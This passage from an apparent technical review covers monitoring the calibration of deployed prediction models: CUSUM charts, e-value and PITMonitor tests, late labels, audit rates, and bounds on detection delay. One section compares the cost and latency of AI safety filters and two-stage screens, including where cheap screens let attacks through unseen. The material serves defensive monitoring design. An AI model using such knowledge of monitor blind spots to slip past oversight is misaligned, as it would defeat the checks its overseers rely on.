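| Scale up | γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Scale down | γ = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

For each new label, the chart compares how probable the outcome was under the altered rate with how probable it was under the score:

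W = log(probability of the outcome under the altered rate / probability under the score)

W is positive if the outcome fits the altered rate better and negative if it fits the score better. The running sum is

S = max(0, previous S + W)

Without the floor at zero, a year of good calibration would push the sum so far down that a new drift would take months to bring it back up.

The next step is to decide how high the sum may go. Franck and colleagues find this control limit by simulation, and they recalculate it at every step because the scores keep changing:

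1. Draw thousands of imaginary sets of outcomes for the current cases, as if the scores were right.
2. Update a running sum for each imaginary set.
3. Set the limit at the value that only a share α of these sums exceeds.
4. Discard the sums above the limit and draw the starting points for the next step from the rest.

The chance of a false alarm is then about α at every step. In simulations with α = 0.005, the average time to a false alarm was 205 to 234 steps, close to the intended 200. When δ or γ doubled or halved, the chart raised an alarm after 14 to 43 steps on average. It took 28 to 43 steps with one case per step and 16 to 20 with three. Larger batches needed fewer steps but more labels in total. The simulated conditions favoured the chart, because it was tuned each time to the exact drift that occurred and the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

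Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. They trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals, but left planes and birds out of the training data. They then corrected the network's scores using 2,500 further images, also without planes or birds. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 monitored images, which had no planes or birds either. From image 3,501 onwards, half the images showed planes or birds, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. The control limit was strict, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 per step.

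That is fast, but half of all images changed at once, and every image had a label immediately. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of object would more likely appear now and then, which would delay the alarm. The "shift up" and "scale down" charts detected the change, but the "shift down" and "scale up" charts missed it. An operator who doesn't know what kind of drift to expect therefore needs more than one chart, and each additional chart adds false alarms.

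### A few steps by hand

Drift A from the worked example raises the event rate among acted-on cases from 40% to 50%. For simplicity, assume every acted-on case has a score of exactly 0.40. The drift then raises the odds of the event from 0.67 to 1, a shift of δ = 1.5.

With this setting, each event adds log(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.223 to the chart's sum, and each case without an event adds log(0.5 / 0.6) = −0.182. The table shows six cases after the drift began, three of them events. Its last two columns use the same ratios without the logarithm.

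| Case | Event? | Added to the sum | CUSUM | Ratio | Product of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.182 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.223 | 0.223 | 1.25 | 1.042 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.223 | 0.446 | 1.25 | 1.302 |
| 4 | No | −0.182 | 0.264 | 0.833 | 1.085 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.223 | 0.487 | 1.25 | 1.356 |
| 6 | No | −0.182 | 0.305 | 0.833 | 1.130 |

Six cases are too few to prove anything, but the direction is clear. The sum rises by about 0.020 per case on average when half the cases are events, whereas at the original rate of 40% it would tend to fall by the same amount. A chart set to δ = 2 would rise only half as fast under drift A, because it is tuned to a larger shift than the one that occurred.

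Each ratio in the table is an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the scores are right. Here the average is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 1. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) explains e-values as bets. Someone starts with 1 unit of money, stakes all they have on each outcome against the claim that the scores are right, and can't expect to make a profit if the claim is true. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the operator looks after every label and stops at any time, provided each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

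If the betting starts when drift A does, then at the drift's average pace the product reaches 20 after about 150 cases, less than a third of a day's acted-on cases. But if the betting starts earlier, each day of 500 acted-on cases without drift lowers the logarithm of the product by about 10. After ten such days, it would take roughly ten days of drift just to bring the product back to 1. E-value monitors for long deployments therefore need some way to restart.

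*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) shows how restarts can work in monitoring predictions of which US borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, so the number of early repayments can jump even though the model still ranks borrowers as well as before. Xu therefore separates the *level*, which corresponds to δ, from the *slope*, which corresponds to γ. Given the number of loans repaid early in a month, which loans they were depends only on the slope. The bank can correct for a change in level by adjusting all predictions up or down, but it has to review the model itself if the slope has fallen.

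To detect a change in slope, Xu starts a new calculation every month. Each calculation gives the range of slopes that fits all the data since it started, and an alarm sounds when no slope lies in all the ranges. In August 2019, for example, the newest range for a regularly retrained model had a lower limit of 0.932, above the upper limit of 0.916 for the range calculated from April 2017 onwards. For a model left unchanged since 2015, the alarm came in April 2018 and indicated a fall in slope. The method mathematically guarantees only that false alarms come at least 20 months apart on average, but in simulations with a constant slope over the same 116 months, only 1.6% to 4.1% of runs had a false alarm.

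### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* describes PITMonitor, an e-value monitor that tests whether the relation between predictions and outcomes has stayed the same. The operator doesn't have to specify the kind of drift in advance.

The name comes from the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which converts each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. For a forecast of a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, this number is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual value. If the forecasts are calibrated, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

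A yes-or-no event needs an extra random step, which Arnold and colleagues define for all forecast distributions with jumps. When the score is 0.40, a case without an event gets a random number between 0 and 0.6, and a case with an event gets one between 0.6 and 1. If 40% of these cases are events, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under drift A, half of them fall above 0.6.

PITMonitor then works as follows:

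1. It ranks each new number among all the numbers so far and divides the rank by their count, with a little randomness to smooth the steps. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
2. It sorts the results into 100 bins and bets that new ones will fall where earlier ones fell most often. If a bin holds 2% of the earlier results instead of the expected 1%, a new result there gives an e-value of 2.
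3. It combines the products of e-values from every possible starting time into a weighted average, so a long quiet period doesn't use up all the evidence.
4. It raises an alarm when this average reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%.

After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change happened. It tries every possible dividing point and picks the one after which the ranks look most uneven. An operator can then check what else happened around that time, such as a software update.

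The test used 10,000 artificial streams from FriedmanDrift, each with 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after it. A neural network predicted a quantity for each case. PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the drift in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in the other 96.2%. The table compares its average detection delay with that of ADWIN, a common drift detector, run with its default settings.

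| Drift | PITMonitor's delay | ADWIN's delay | PITMonitor's error in dating the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, everywhere | 77 cases | 27 cases | 1.2 cases |
| Gradual, everywhere | 189 cases | 27 cases | 6.8 cases |
| Starts in one region and spreads in three stages | 1,919 cases | 115 cases | 1,839 cases |

On this benchmark, ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor in every scenario and had fewer false alarms (0.9%). Several other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. PITMonitor's advantage is its guarantee on false alarms, since ADWIN's can accumulate as the stream grows. ADWIN also monitors prediction errors rather than calibration, so it could miss a model that becomes overconfident while its errors stay the same.

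The last row of the table is a concern for drift B, which also starts in a small part of the cases. There, PITMonitor needed most of the 2,500 cases after the drift began to raise an alarm, and it usually dated the change to the drift's strongest stage instead of its beginning.

A long quiet period makes a later change harder to detect in two ways. The bins are full of old results, so the betting adapts slowly. Meanwhile, each new case is ranked against a growing number of cases from after the change, so the ranks gradually become evenly spread again. If the evidence builds too slowly, it can fade before it triggers an alarm. Detectors that compare recent cases with a moving reference period have a similar problem, because they have no difference to find once both periods contain only cases from after the change.

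PITMonitor doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. It tests for change, so it raises no alarm for a model that has always been equally badly calibrated, but may raise one when somebody fixes that model. The operator has to look at the distribution of the transformed outcomes after the alarm to see whether calibration improved or worsened.

### Alarms for one direction only

If only one kind of error is dangerous, the bets can be limited to that kind. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, does this for a simulated robot whose software estimates its position as a range that should contain the true position 90% of the time. The monitor bets that the true position falls inside less often than that and raises an alarm when the product of e-values exceeds 20. Ranges that are too wide only make the robot more cautious, and they make an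 alarm less likely.

Valentin added a small, steady drift to the robot's movement that the software did not account for, and ran 20 tests of 500 steps each at each of three drift strengths.

| Drift compared with the baseline | Runs with an alarm | Median time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 of 20 | None |
| Same | 3 of 20 | About step 330 |
| Double | 9 of 20 | About step 143 |

The monitor raises alarms more often and sooner as the problem grows, but it missed the problem in more than half of the runs even at double strength. At half strength it raised no alarms, although the software was still wrong about the robot's movement. Either the error was harmless or 500 steps were too few to find it. Alarms were absent partly because the monitor checks a random direction at each step, and many directions had little error.

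One-sided bets suit systems with a threshold because only overestimates do harm among acted-on cases. An operator could therefore run just the "shift down" chart on those cases. Under drift A, the chart's sum would tend to fall, so it would not raise an alarm about a change that makes the actions more worthwhile. Valentin also describes tests with a tolerance, which accept errors up to a size that engineers have agreed on. Without a tolerance, a monitor with enough labels will eventually raise an alarm over an error too small to matter.

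### When the guarantee doesn't hold

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. PITMonitor's guarantee assumes that, without drift, the transformed outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows how badly a similar monitor can perform when such an assumption fails. That monitor also turned ranks into bets, and it controlled the updates of a system that corrected forecasts on five real data streams. At the 5% level, about 7 of 135 runs should have had a false alarm, but all 135 had at least one.

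The real streams may have contained genuine changes, since Han and Qu had only made sure that nobody had corrupted the labels. But the full system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. When they gave the monitor independent random numbers, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The code was therefore sound, and the false alarms came from the numbers it received. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so neighbouring labels overlapped almost completely, and the monitor's alarms changed the system it was monitoring.

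Most fraud and hospital systems are less extreme, but their outcomes aren't fully independent. For example, one gang may attack hundreds of cards in an afternoon. Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor on data without drift, for as long as it will run in practice. For a calibration monitor, an operator could simulate outcomes from the logged scores. That would reveal programming errors and badly set limits but not the effects of dependence, so it would be wise to replay a stable period of real outcomes too.

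### Tests that receive only scores above the threshold

Any of these monitors can run on acted-on cases alone. For e-values, Henzi and Ziegel show that an analyst may restrict a test to cases that meet a condition, provided the condition is known when the forecast is made. Every other case gets an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. A score of 0.20 or more is such a condition, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds, but the test checks only whether scores in that range are right.

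In the worked example, 9,500 of the 10,000 daily cases have an e-value of 1 regardless of their outcomes. The roughly 95 additional misses a day under drift B therefore do not change the product of the e-values, and any alarm would be a coincidence. The CUSUM chart is also unaffected, because the excluded cases add nothing to the sum and are not used to simulate the limits. PITMonitor would rank acted-on cases only against each other.

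The formula with δ and γ can hide this gap. An operator who has fitted both numbers to acted-on cases can enter a score of 0.08 and get a corrected probability, but this assumes that the same curve continues below the threshold. Under drift B, the fitted values would stay at 1 and the formula would return 0.01 for a score of 0.01, although the true rate has doubled.

The restricted tests also stop being valid if anything besides the score helps decide which cases get a label. In the earlier example of an analyst who dismisses harmless-looking cases, 43% of the remaining 60 are events, although their score of 0.30 was right for the full 100. Suppose a monitor receives only those 60 and bets on an event rate of 0.40. The average e-value is then 0.433 × (0.4 / 0.3) + 0.567 × (0.6 / 0.7) = 1.06, which is more than the permitted 1. The product would typically pass 20 after about 80 such cases,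 even though nothing has drifted. Even if the score alone decides which cases get a label, the result describes the score's calibration only if the action doesn't change the outcome.

Changing the action threshold can cause a false alarm in PITMonitor. If the model was always poorly calibrated between 0.10 and 0.20, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 brings those cases into the stream for the first time. This changes the distribution of transformed outcomes and may trigger an alarm even though the model has not changed.

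### What late labels do to each test

*The STRAND Chart* explains that the usual CUSUM charts for surgery include a patient only after a fixed period has passed, which was 30 days in a well-known set of British heart operations. If surgery became more dangerous on 1 March, the first affected patients would enter the chart on 31 March, so it would contain no evidence of the change before then. No choice of test can remove this delay, which is added to the minimum time any test needs to detect a change at a given false alarm rate.

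When outcomes take a long time to arrive, a detector may not raise an alarm in time to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raised an alarm when the share of correct positive predictions fell by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the model began to fail when labels were immediate, but it did not come before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental health outcomes.

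Shortening the waiting period changes what the monitor measures. A chart of deaths within 30 days can miss an increase in deaths after two months. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) states that the chosen follow-up time greatly affects a chart's conclusions. The software it describes also offers charts that follow survival in continuous time, so a death can count as soon as it happens. These charts need a model of when events occur, which a score that gives only the probability of an event doesn't provide.

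Using each label as soon as it arrives can be worse than waiting, because labels for events and non-events often arrive at different speeds. A customer may report fraud within days, but a payment counts as genuine only after several weeks without a complaint. The first labels from any day are then nearly all events. In the example with scores of 0.40, each event multiplies the product by 1.25, so 14 events in a row raise it from 1 to 23 and trigger an alarm even in a perfectly calibrated system. The remedy is to give every case the same waiting period and enter cases in the order they were predicted, even if some labels are available sooner. This also keeps PITMonitor's estimate of when a change occurred meaningful, since the estimate refers to positions in the stream.

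Late labels can also make it invalid to multiply e-values. The product is valid if each score is correct given all earlier outcomes, but with a delay, the model makes new predictions before those outcomes are available. This does not matter if the cases are independent. If they share a cause, however, such as one gang behind many payments, a whole week of outcomes can be surprising together, and multiplying their e-values counts one surprise as hundreds of separate ones.

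Grob and colleagues faced this problem with inflation forecasts made up to twelve months ahead. They used a method from Arnold and colleagues that splits the predictions into interleaved streams so that, within each stream, every outcome is known before the next prediction. With a one-week delay and daily batches, there would be seven streams, one for each day of the week. The monitor records the highest product each stream has reached and averages these values. For a delay of h steps, the threshold must be multiplied by e × log(h), where e is about 2.718. With seven streams, it rises from 20 to about 106. Each stream also gets only a seventh of the labels, so evidence builds more slowly. Grob and colleagues acknowledge that this method has less power to detect miscalibration than the simple product.

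Another approach is to fill in the missing labels. Prati and de Faria count each pending case with the model's own probability until its label arrives. This can help to estimate measures such as the share of events found, but they show that any calibration error in the probabilities carries over into the estimate. In a calibration monitor, this masks miscalibration, because a pending case with a score of 0.40 counts as 0.40 of an event and so matches its score. If four fifths of the acted-on cases were still pending, drift A's gap of 0.10 would appear as only 0.02.

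## How does checking fewer predictions change cost and speed of detection?

Checking fewer predictions delays the detection of drift in every design, because a calibration monitor depends on labels and fewer checks produce fewer labels. It can also make a system respond sooner, but only when the check comes before the action.

### Checks before and after the action

Suppose a check takes 2 seconds. It delays a case only if the system waits for the result before acting.

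| When the check runs | Share of cases checked | Average added time | Longest added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 100% | 2 s | 2 s |
| Before acting | 5% | 0.1 s | 2 s |
| After acting | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| After acting | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Checking 5% of predictions instead of all of them cuts the average delay across all predictions to a twentieth, but each checked case still waits just as long. If the system checks only the cases it is about to act on, the whole delay falls on those cases, which the average doesn't show. For example, a thief may be using a card during the delay before the system freezes it.

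Many systems use a fast check on everything to choose the cases for a slow one. If the fast check takes f seconds, the slow one takes s seconds, and a share p of cases goes on to the slow one, then

average added time = f + p × s

longest added time = f + s

CT0 is a small language model that gives a quick verdict and writes out an answer only when that verdict is uncertain. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) timed this arrangement on three security tasks.

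| Task | Cases sent to the slow check | Fast check alone | Fast check, then slow if needed | Slow check on every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting phishing emails | 0.7% | 61 ms | 65 ms | 635 ms |
| Judging whether an AI agent's behaviour is risky | 8.9% | 81 ms | 133 ms | 568 ms |
| Finding vulnerabilities in Java code | 35% | 111 ms | 335 ms | 616 ms |

The formula reproduces these averages to within a few milliseconds. The slowest cases gained much less, because a case that needs the slow check has to go through both stages. In the code task, the 95th-percentile time was 877 ms with two stages and 951 ms with the slow check alone. The two-stage version was two percentage points less accurate than the slow check on the agent task, but far more accurate on phishing, because the quick verdicts there were better than the written ones.

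When only a few events are checked, the delay for those events can be far longer than the average. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a two-day test in which simple detectors processed 422,509 security events a day, at 11 microseconds each, and passed 85 of them to a language model. The slower of the two models tested took 6.1 seconds per event. This adds about 1.2 milliseconds per event when averaged over all events, but the delay for each of the 85 most suspicious events is about 5,000 times as long. The model calls cost $0.76 a day. At the same price per call, checking every event would cost about $3,800 a day.

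Checking every case can be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that reads each request to an AI system and outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". At 5 to 50 requests per second, its median time, excluding the network, was 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 ms. At the highest load, the slowest 1% took more than 104 ms.

A check can also run while the system is still working. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence of a chatbot's reply while the chatbot writes the next one, and shows the user only those that pass. The user notices a wait mainly at the first sentence. The filter caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe ones. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning check separately from the reply to keep latency low. The user then doesn't have to wait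 for the check, but may see a harmful reply before it finishes.

A calibration monitor doesn't have to stop any particular action, so it can always run afterwards. Serving latency is therefore no reason to leave predictions unaudited, though it may be a good reason to limit checks that block actions.

### What a cheap screen saves and what it misses

Saving money is a better reason to check fewer predictions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computing costs of several filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. On a scale where an older filter costs 100, a classifier that reads every exchange costs 150. A two-stage version, in which a smaller classifier reads everything and passes about 10% to a larger one, costs 27.8. The final version costs 3.5. Its first stage is a probe that reuses calculations Claude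 has already made and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

Checking a smaller share of traffic explains only part of the saving. The two-stage version cut the cost of the single classifier by a factor of 5.4, but updating the large classifier accounted for a factor of three, leaving about two for the two-stage design. The small classifier then made up 77% of the remaining cost, so passing on fewer cases would hardly have helped. The next big saving came from a screen that cost almost nothing.

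A poor screen can cancel out the benefit of a good check. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested a model called Jev that reads web traffic and flags likely attacks. Running it on ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. Alone, it flagged 99% of path traversal attacks, which try to read files outside the permitted folders, although its screens had seen no such attacks in training. When Jev received only the 20% of traffic that a screen ranked highest, the result depended on the screen:

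| Screen | Path traversal attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| None (Jev reads everything) | 99% |
| Fixed rules | 97% |
| A small language model (ModernBERT) | 79% |
| A model that counts short strings of characters | 19% |

Even with the fixed rules as the screen, the system flagged only 29% of attempts to bypass a login, because the rules scored every request zero in 80% of those attacks. Jev's record on the traffic it received would not show these misses.

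Suppose Anthropic's final filter also sent a random 1% of the exchanges that pass the probe to the larger classifier, after the reply had gone out. The larger classifier would then read about 6.4% of traffic instead of 5.5%, and no user would wait any longer. Its verdicts are not perfect labels, but they would show whether the probe had started to miss things that the larger classifier can recognise.

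### How many labels a drift needs

Detection delay depends on how many labels arrive each day and how much each one reveals. Under drift A, the CUSUM worked out by hand rose by about 0.020 per case on average. That number is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new event rate r and the tolerated rate τ:

kl(r, τ) = r × log(r / τ) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r) / (1 − τ))

The logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. For a rate above τ, it measures the average evidence one label adds against the claim that the rate is still τ or lower. The tolerated rate τ is a property of a group of cases and is unrelated to the threshold t for acting.

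For an e-value monitor with an alarm limit of A, the logarithm of the product has to reach log A, which takes roughly this many labels:

log A / kl(r, τ)

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that for large A, no monitor with the same control of false alarms can do substantially better, even if it labels every case. The limit A keeps the chance of a false alarm within the first m labels to at most m / A. For A = 10⁶, log A is 13.8.

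| | Drift A | Drift B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the labels come from | Acted-on cases | Cases not acted on |
| Tolerated event rate τ | 40% | 1% |
| New event rate r | 50% | 2% |
| kl(r, τ) | 0.0204 | 0.0039 |
| Labels needed | about 677 | about 3,530 |
| Labels a day | 500 | 95 (1% audit rate) |
| Detection delay | 1.4 days | 37 days |

Detecting drift B takes about five times as many labels, and about a fifth as many arrive each day, so detection takes 27 times as long. By the time the alarm is raised, the auditors would have found about 71 events where they expected 35. The divergence under drift B is zero among acted-on cases, so no number of labels from those cases would be enough to detect it.

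The estimates leave out how far the last label overshoots the limit. Cao's upper bound for a monitor that knows the new rate and labels every case comes to 688 labels for drift A and 3,707 for drift B. A real monitor doesn't know the new rate, so it needs somewhat more.

Small drifts take far longer to detect than large ones, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change. If the event rate among the unchecked cases rose to 1.5% instead of 2%, detection would take about 12,600 labels, or 133 days at the 1% audit rate. Raising τ to tolerate small changes slows detection for the same reason. If an operator set τ at 1.2% instead of 1% to avoid alarms about trivial changes, detecting Drift B would take about 6,100 labels, and the delay would grow from 37 to 65 days.

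Allowing many more false alarms speeds up detection only modestly. Lowering A from 10⁶ to 10⁴ weakens the guarantee against them by a factor of 100 but shortens the delay by a third, to 25 days.

### What a higher audit rate is worth

At a fixed audit rate, the delay is inversely proportional to the rate. Drift B adds about 95 misses a day, which gives these totals:

| Audit rate among cases not acted on | Labels a day | Detection delay | Extra misses before the alarm |
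|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never detected | No limit |
| 0.2% | 19 | 186 days | about 17,700 |
| 1% | 95 | 37 days | about 3,500 |
| 5% | 475 | 7 days | about 700 |
| 100% | 9,500 | 9 hours | about 35 |

The first few audits are worth the most, and an operator can compare their cost with the harm they prevent. Suppose each label costs 0.4 units, a little under half the cost of a needless action, and a drift like B begins once a year. With n labels a day, the labels cost 146n units a year. The drift costs 380 units a day for 3,530 / n days, or about 1.34 million / n units. The total is lowest at about 96 labels a day, almost exactly a 1% audit rate. At that rate, labels and drift each cost about 14,000 units a year.

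The best number of labels depends on the square roots of the label price and the drift frequency. If labels cost four times as much, the operator should buy half as many. The same is true if drifts come once every four years instead of once a year. The operator has to guess the drift frequency, because a monitor that has never covered these cases provides no data on it. But because of the square root, a guess that is wrong by a factor of four changes the best number of labels only by a factor of two.

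An operator with no budget for extra labels can move some of the existing ones. In the next table, the total stays at 500 labels a day.

| Labels a day for acted-on cases | Labels a day for other cases | Delay for drift A | Delay for drift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1.4 days | Never detected |
| 400 | 100 | 1.7 days | 35 days |
| 250 | 250 | 2.7 days | 14 days |
| 80 | 420 | 8.5 days | 8.4 days |

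Moving the first 100 labels delays the detection of drift A by about eight hours but makes drift B detectable. That is a very good trade, especially because drift A makes the actions more worthwhile. A harmful drift in the acted-on cases would be about as quick to detect. If their event rate fell from 40% to 30%, a monitor for decreases would need about 640 labels.

The trade is possible only when labelling is a separate task, such as reading patient charts. If the label comes from an investigation that has to happen anyway, skipping the label saves no time, and the 100 audits are extra work.

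### Audit rates that rise after suspicious labels

A fixed audit rate uses as many labels in a quiet month as in the week after a drift. An alternative is to label few cases while the results look normal and more when they don't. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, propose a version of the CUSUM chart, called DE-CuSum, that works this way:

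1. The chart starts by using every observation and updates its running sum as usual.
2. When the sum falls below zero, the chart stops taking observations.
3. During the pause, the sum rises by a small fixed amount per skipped observation. The further it fell, the longer the pause.
4. When the sum is back at zero, the chart starts observing again. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches the usual limit.

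The fixed amount in step 3 determines how many observations the chart uses while nothing is wrong. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) explains that the alarm limit can stay the same because the DE-CuSum sum is never higher than the sum of an ordinary chart that uses every observation, so it can't reach the limit earlier.

Banerjee and Veeravalli compared DE-CuSum with a chart that skips observations by tossing a coin, which amounts to a fixed audit rate. DE-CuSum detected changes significantly faster with the same number of observations. They also proved that its delay is the best possible when false alarms become extremely rare. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* reports a similar result for a related rule that assumes some knowledge of when changes tend to happen. In tests on normally distributed data, that rule cut the number of observations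 by more than half, and its delay was within 10% of the delay when using every observation.

Halving the number of observations is a mild restriction compared with a 1% audit rate. Banerjee and Veeravalli point out that, for the related rule, a smaller observation budget requires rarer false alarms for the theory to describe the rule's performance well.

*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends the idea by letting the monitor choose between several kinds of observation, or none, with a cap on how often it may use them. An operator could apply this to the choice between a quick automated verdict and an expert's review. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021), another extension, monitors a model's accuracy and asks for labels more often when the estimate nears the lowest acceptable level. It also responds to unusual inputs and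 limits the gap between two labels, so monitoring continues even during a long run of reassuring results. On eight data streams, it balanced accuracy and label cost better than a fixed schedule.

### The wait for the next label

Between two labels, a rule that relies on past labels learns nothing. Cao proves that this puts a floor under the detection delay. Let b be the label rate, meaning the average share of cases that the rule labels while nothing is wrong. Counted in cases, the worst-case delay is at least

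log A / kl(r, τ) + 1 / b − smaller terms

The worst-case detection delay accounts for every possible starting time for the drift and every history before it. With one label every 100 cases, the worst moment for drift to start is just after a label, because the next 99 cases are unlabeled. If drift starts at a random moment, an average of 49.5 unlabeled cases pass before the next label.

In the proof, the rule has no evidence of the drift until the first label after it, so until then it schedules labels exactly as it would have without the drift. Any schedule with about b × K labels in K cases leaves gaps between labels, and the average distance from one label to the next is about 1/b cases.

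Cao compares the drifted stream with a hypothetical safe stream whose event rate is exactly τ. The monitor must raise an alarm soon on the drifted stream but almost never on the safe one. Telling the two apart that reliably requires a total divergence of about log A, and each case contributes at most kl(r, τ), even if the monitor labels it.

Finally, the wait for the first new label and the time needed to gather evidence add up rather than overlap, because the safe stream is constructed to look identical to the drifted one until that label arrives. All the evidence therefore has to come after the wait.

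The result depends on several conditions:

- The rule keeps to its label budget on at least one sufficiently long stretch of safe data, whose length is fixed in advance. The budget doesn't restrict labelling after the drift.
- The chance of a false alarm within the first s cases is at most s / A, for every s up to the end of an initial window.
- Cases are independent, with one fixed distribution before the drift and another after it, and the event rate before the drift is no higher than τ.
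- The rule chooses cases from its label history alone. If a drift also changes the inputs, a rule that reacts to inputs can avoid the wait.

The condition on false alarms must require more than an average run length of at least A. Cao shows this with a monitor that makes a single random draw at the start. With probability 99%, it raises an alarm on the first case and never requests a label. With probability 1%, it labels every case, so it never has to wait between labels, and it uses an alarm limit 100 times as high. Its average label rate is 1%, and its average time to a false alarm is at least A because the rare long runs make up for the immediate alarms. The monitor therefore passes a test based only on averages, although nobody would use it because it almost always gives a false alarm at once.

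### How much an adaptive rule could gain

For drift B and a label rate of 1%, the two main terms of Cao's bound are 3,530 and 100 cases, or about nine hours of traffic in total. A fixed 1% audit rate needs 353,000 cases, or 37 days, to collect the same evidence. The difference is so large because the bound allows the rule to label every case once there are signs of drift.

Few operators could do that. If staff can label at most 500 cases a day and stop all other work at the first sign of trouble, collecting 3,530 labels still takes about seven days. That is five times as fast as the fixed rate, and it requires no extra labels in quiet periods except after a false suspicion.

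The wait for the next label hardly matters in this example, but it matters more when a failure is drastic or cases are few. Suppose a hospital scores 20 patients a day, audits 1% of those it doesn't act on, and the event rate among them jumps from 1% to 50%. Nine labels would be enough evidence, but the next label could come only after about 100 more of these patients, which would take at least five days.

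The bound is approximate because it describes what happens as A grows and b shrinks. At A = 10⁶, the smaller terms it leaves out are not negligible. For drift B, one of them alone amounts to about 2,000 cases.

It is also an open question whether any rule based on label history can reach the bound. With random audits, the average wait for the next label is 1/b cases, which is the minimum for the waiting term. To reach the whole bound, a rule would also have to collect evidence at full speed after that label, without exceeding its budget in safe periods. Cao's rule labels cases until its score falls below zero, then pauses for a fixed time. Its delay grows in proportion to 1/b, as the bound does, but with a larger multiplier, because a few normal labels after the drift can trigger another pause.

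Late labels reduce the advantage of adaptive rules. If every label takes 21 days to arrive, the fixed 1% audit rate detects drift B after 58 days instead of 37. An adaptive rule can't respond to the drift before day 21, and the extra labels it requests arrive from day 42 onwards. Even if it responds to the first labels, detection takes about 45 days at 500 labels a day. The operator can avoid the second wait by auditing older cases whose outcomes are already known, which reduces the best possible delay to about 28 days. This requires keeping the scores and records of cases that weren't originally chosen for audit.

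## What can go wrong among the predictions that nobody checks?

An operator who audits no cases below the threshold never detects drift B. The table compares a day at the start with a day during the drift.

| | At the start | Under drift B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500 | 500 |
| Mean score of acted-on cases | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Event rate of acted-on cases | 40% | 40% |
| Needless actions | 300 | 300 |
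| Misses | 95 | about 190 |
| Share of all events caught | 68% | about 51% |
| Cost of all errors | 680 units | about 1,060 units |

The operator has data for only the first four rows, and none of those rows change. Meanwhile, the share of events the system catches falls from about two thirds to about half.

The 95 additional misses add 380 units of loss a day, but only part of that is avoidable. Someone who could recognise the 190 new cases would act on all of them, including 95 that don't need action. Those needless actions would add 95 units, so the avoidable loss is 380 − 95 = 285 units a day. Over a month, that is about 8,600 units, more than the system's ordinary errors cause in twelve days.

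### Why the overall calibration error barely moves

Even with labels for all 10,000 cases, the drift would look trivial in the usual summary figure, expected calibration error. This error would rise from 0 to only about 0.0095, because the 95 unexpected events are averaged over 10,000 cases. With the three score groups of the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of roughly 0.002 on one day's labels by chance alone. A careful analyst could therefore detect the change, but few people would worry about an error of less than one percentage point.

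Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, treat an ECE above 0.05 as one of three signs of poor calibration. This cutoff would be a poor choice for rare events. In the worked example, an ECE of 0.05 would allow 500 unexpected misses a day, more than the total number of events at the start. The cutoff makes more sense for the loans they studied, where defaults are common. Of the loans granted in 2013, 15.6% defaulted, as did 23.3% of those granted in 2016.

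In the same study, Shoeibi and colleagues tested how small a change their protocol could detect by altering between 1.5% and 9.2% of the labels. It detected only the larger alterations. Drift B adds unexpected events in less than 1% of cases. The comparison is rough because the event rates are very different, but it suggests that even an audit with every label can miss a drift of this size.

Among cases scored below 0.05, the model predicts about 55 events a day, but under drift B about 149 occur, 2.7 times as many.

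### What labels from one region can prove

Cao proves exactly when a monitor can detect excess errors if it labels every case in one region and none elsewhere. Count an error whenever the system takes the wrong action, so that both needless actions and misses are errors. Let τ be the largest share of all cases in which the operator tolerates an error. If the true share is above τ, the monitor can detect this only when

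errors inside the audited region / all cases > τ

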